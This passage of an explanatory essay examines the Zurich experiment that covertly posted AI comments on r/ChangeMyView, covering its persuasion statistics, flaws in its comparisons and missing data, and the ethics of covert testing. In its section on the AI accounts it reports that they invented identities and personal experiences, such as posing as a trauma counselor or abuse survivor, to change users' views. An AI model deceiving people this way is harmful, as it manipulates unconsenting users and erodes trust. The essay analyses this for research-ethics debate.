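| AI that saw only the post | 16.8% | 12–23% |
| AI trained on comments that had won deltas | 9.0% | 5–14% |
| Human users | 2.7% | 2–3% |

The experiment randomized only which kind of AI replied to each post, so the abstract's conclusion that AI was three to six times as persuasive as people comes from a comparison that wasn't randomized. The human figure covers users' direct replies to posts, including hasty ones, while each AI comment was the best of 16 drafts. The AI also replied only to posts that didn't require recent knowledge. In trying to make the comparison fairer, the researchers found that the AI's speed didn't explain its lead, and that the two better versions of the AI outperformed at least 96% of experienced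 users who had already earned at least 30 deltas.

Missing data are another problem. The AI commented on 1,061 posts, but the researchers dropped every post that was later deleted, which left 478. If the three conditions were about equal in size, the AI received around 70 deltas on those 478 posts, or 15%. If none of the people who deleted their posts would have awarded a delta, the rate across all 1,061 would be under 7%. That is still more than twice the human rate, but it is unclear from the abstract whether the human figure also leaves out deleted posts. Deletion is also a post-treatment variable, since the replies may lead people to delete their posts.

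A delta shows that the poster publicly acknowledged some change of view, but not how large the change was, whether it lasted or whether other readers were persuaded. Posters on this forum have invited people to change their minds, so they may be easier to persuade than most people. Alpert and Adams (2025), in *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person*, add that some posters may themselves have been bots.

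The most intrusive part of the experiment was inferring people's traits without their permission. The randomized comparison was too imprecise to show whether this made the AI more persuasive. The success rate was 1.2 percentage points higher when the researchers inferred traits, with a 95% confidence interval from about −7 to 10.

### What the AI accounts wrote

Reddit later let the moderators release an archive of the AI's comments. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, used a language model to classify 1,532 of them. The AI claimed an identity of its own, such as a profession or an experience, in 42.9% of these comments, and referred to the identity of the poster or another group in 46.1%. About 65% appealed to personal experience, which an AI can only invent, and 75% cited outside sources such as laws or research. The AI disagreed with or corrected the poster in 93.3% of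 the comments, but it also conceded something in 72.6%.

Jaidka and Ahmed contrast this with earlier studies of human arguments on the forum, in which most comments made no claim to authority. They didn't compare AI and human comments from the same discussions, so differences in topic may explain part of the contrast. They also didn't test which tactics won deltas, and the archive doesn't show which condition each comment came from.

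The invented experiences still affect what the experiment can show. If a poster changed their mind because a supposed abuse survivor disagreed with them, the delta shows that a false identity was persuasive, not that the AI argued better than people. Such evidence is relevant to malicious uses of AI, but less so to a chatbot that discloses it is an AI.

### Whether covert tests are justified

The argument for covert tests is that malicious actors won't ask for permission, so people need to know what AI can do to those who aren't expecting it. *Can AI Change Your View?* points out that many earlier experiments used paid participants who knew researchers were observing them. Its research team told the forum's moderators that the study wouldn't have been feasible if they had disclosed the AI, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules.

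The moderators replied that a gap in the research doesn't entitle anyone to experiment on people without their consent. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the information scientist Casey Fiesler calls the study "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". The harm may extend beyond the people who received AI replies. Sarah Gilbert of Cornell University asked whether the forum could still serve its purpose if members no longer trusted that they were talking with people.

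Hurst takes a position between these two. She would allow a study without prior consent if the risk is low, no other method can answer the question, and the knowledge is worth it. Researchers would also need permission from whoever is responsible for the community, and would have to debrief participants as soon as possible and let them withdraw their data. The Zurich experiment failed at least two of these conditions, because the researchers didn't ask the moderators for permission and posing as a trauma counselor probably made the study more than low-risk.

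Critics of the experiment say that OpenAI had already found a more ethical method. OpenAI used a downloaded copy of the forum's posts and asked recruited testers to evaluate replies. This deceives no one on the forum, but it measures how persuasive the testers find a reply, and such ratings poorly predict which messages change minds. Some questions require researchers to study whether participants' own opinions change, but those participants can still consent.

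### Designs that withhold only some of the truth

Researchers can ask people to use a chatbot for several weeks and tell them that its behavior may vary, without saying how. Kalla's eight-week experiment probably relied on this kind of consent, because participants used a custom-built chatbot and the persuasion would not have been stealthy if they had known about it. A consent form that mentioned political persuasion could have put people on guard and made the effect smaller. Researchers could measure this by randomizing how much the form reveals, then comparing how many people join and how far their opinions move.

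Delaying the debriefing until after the last survey keeps it from weakening the effect during the study. But if people are debriefed only at the end of that survey, those who don't return will never learn the truth. In Chen and colleagues' first experiment, that would have been 34% of participants. It is better to contact everyone separately. For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), which tested a biased writing assistant, researchers later sent participants an explanation of the study and a link to a nonpartisan overview of the issue. They paid participants $0.50 to read it, and 1,469 did. Delay is harder to justify if people might act on a false belief in the meantime, for example by refusing a vaccine.

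Harmless topics make deception easier to justify. Tomaino, for example, misled some participants about whether they were talking with a person, but only in conversations about topics like when to exercise. This is a good way to study how people respond to a supposed human or AI, but it can't show how large the effect would be on a political opinion that people care about defending.

Partnerships with platforms could make experiments more realistic, but a company's permission isn't the same as its users' consent. In a study that became public in 2014, Facebook altered the feeds of more than 689,000 users to influence their emotions. Defenders of the study said Facebook's data policy allowed this, but it still caused an uproar. *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, by Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias, condemns the Zurich experiment but argues that open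 experiments can serve the public. The r/ChangeMyView moderators say they are happy to help researchers who approach them first, but not by allowing undisclosed AI comments.

A forum willing to host such a test could ask members to consent to receiving some unlabeled AI-written replies over the next six months. Software would randomly assign each consenting member's posts to receive a reply from either an AI or a skilled human recruited for the study. Members could also rate their opinion before and after reading the reply, which would show how far they moved. If AI replies won deltas on 17% of posts and human replies on 10%, researchers would need about 370 posts per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The total, about 740, is fewer than the Zurich accounts commented on, and the test would provide the randomized human comparison that their experiment lacked. Members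 might read replies more suspiciously, but they would do so for both AI and human replies.
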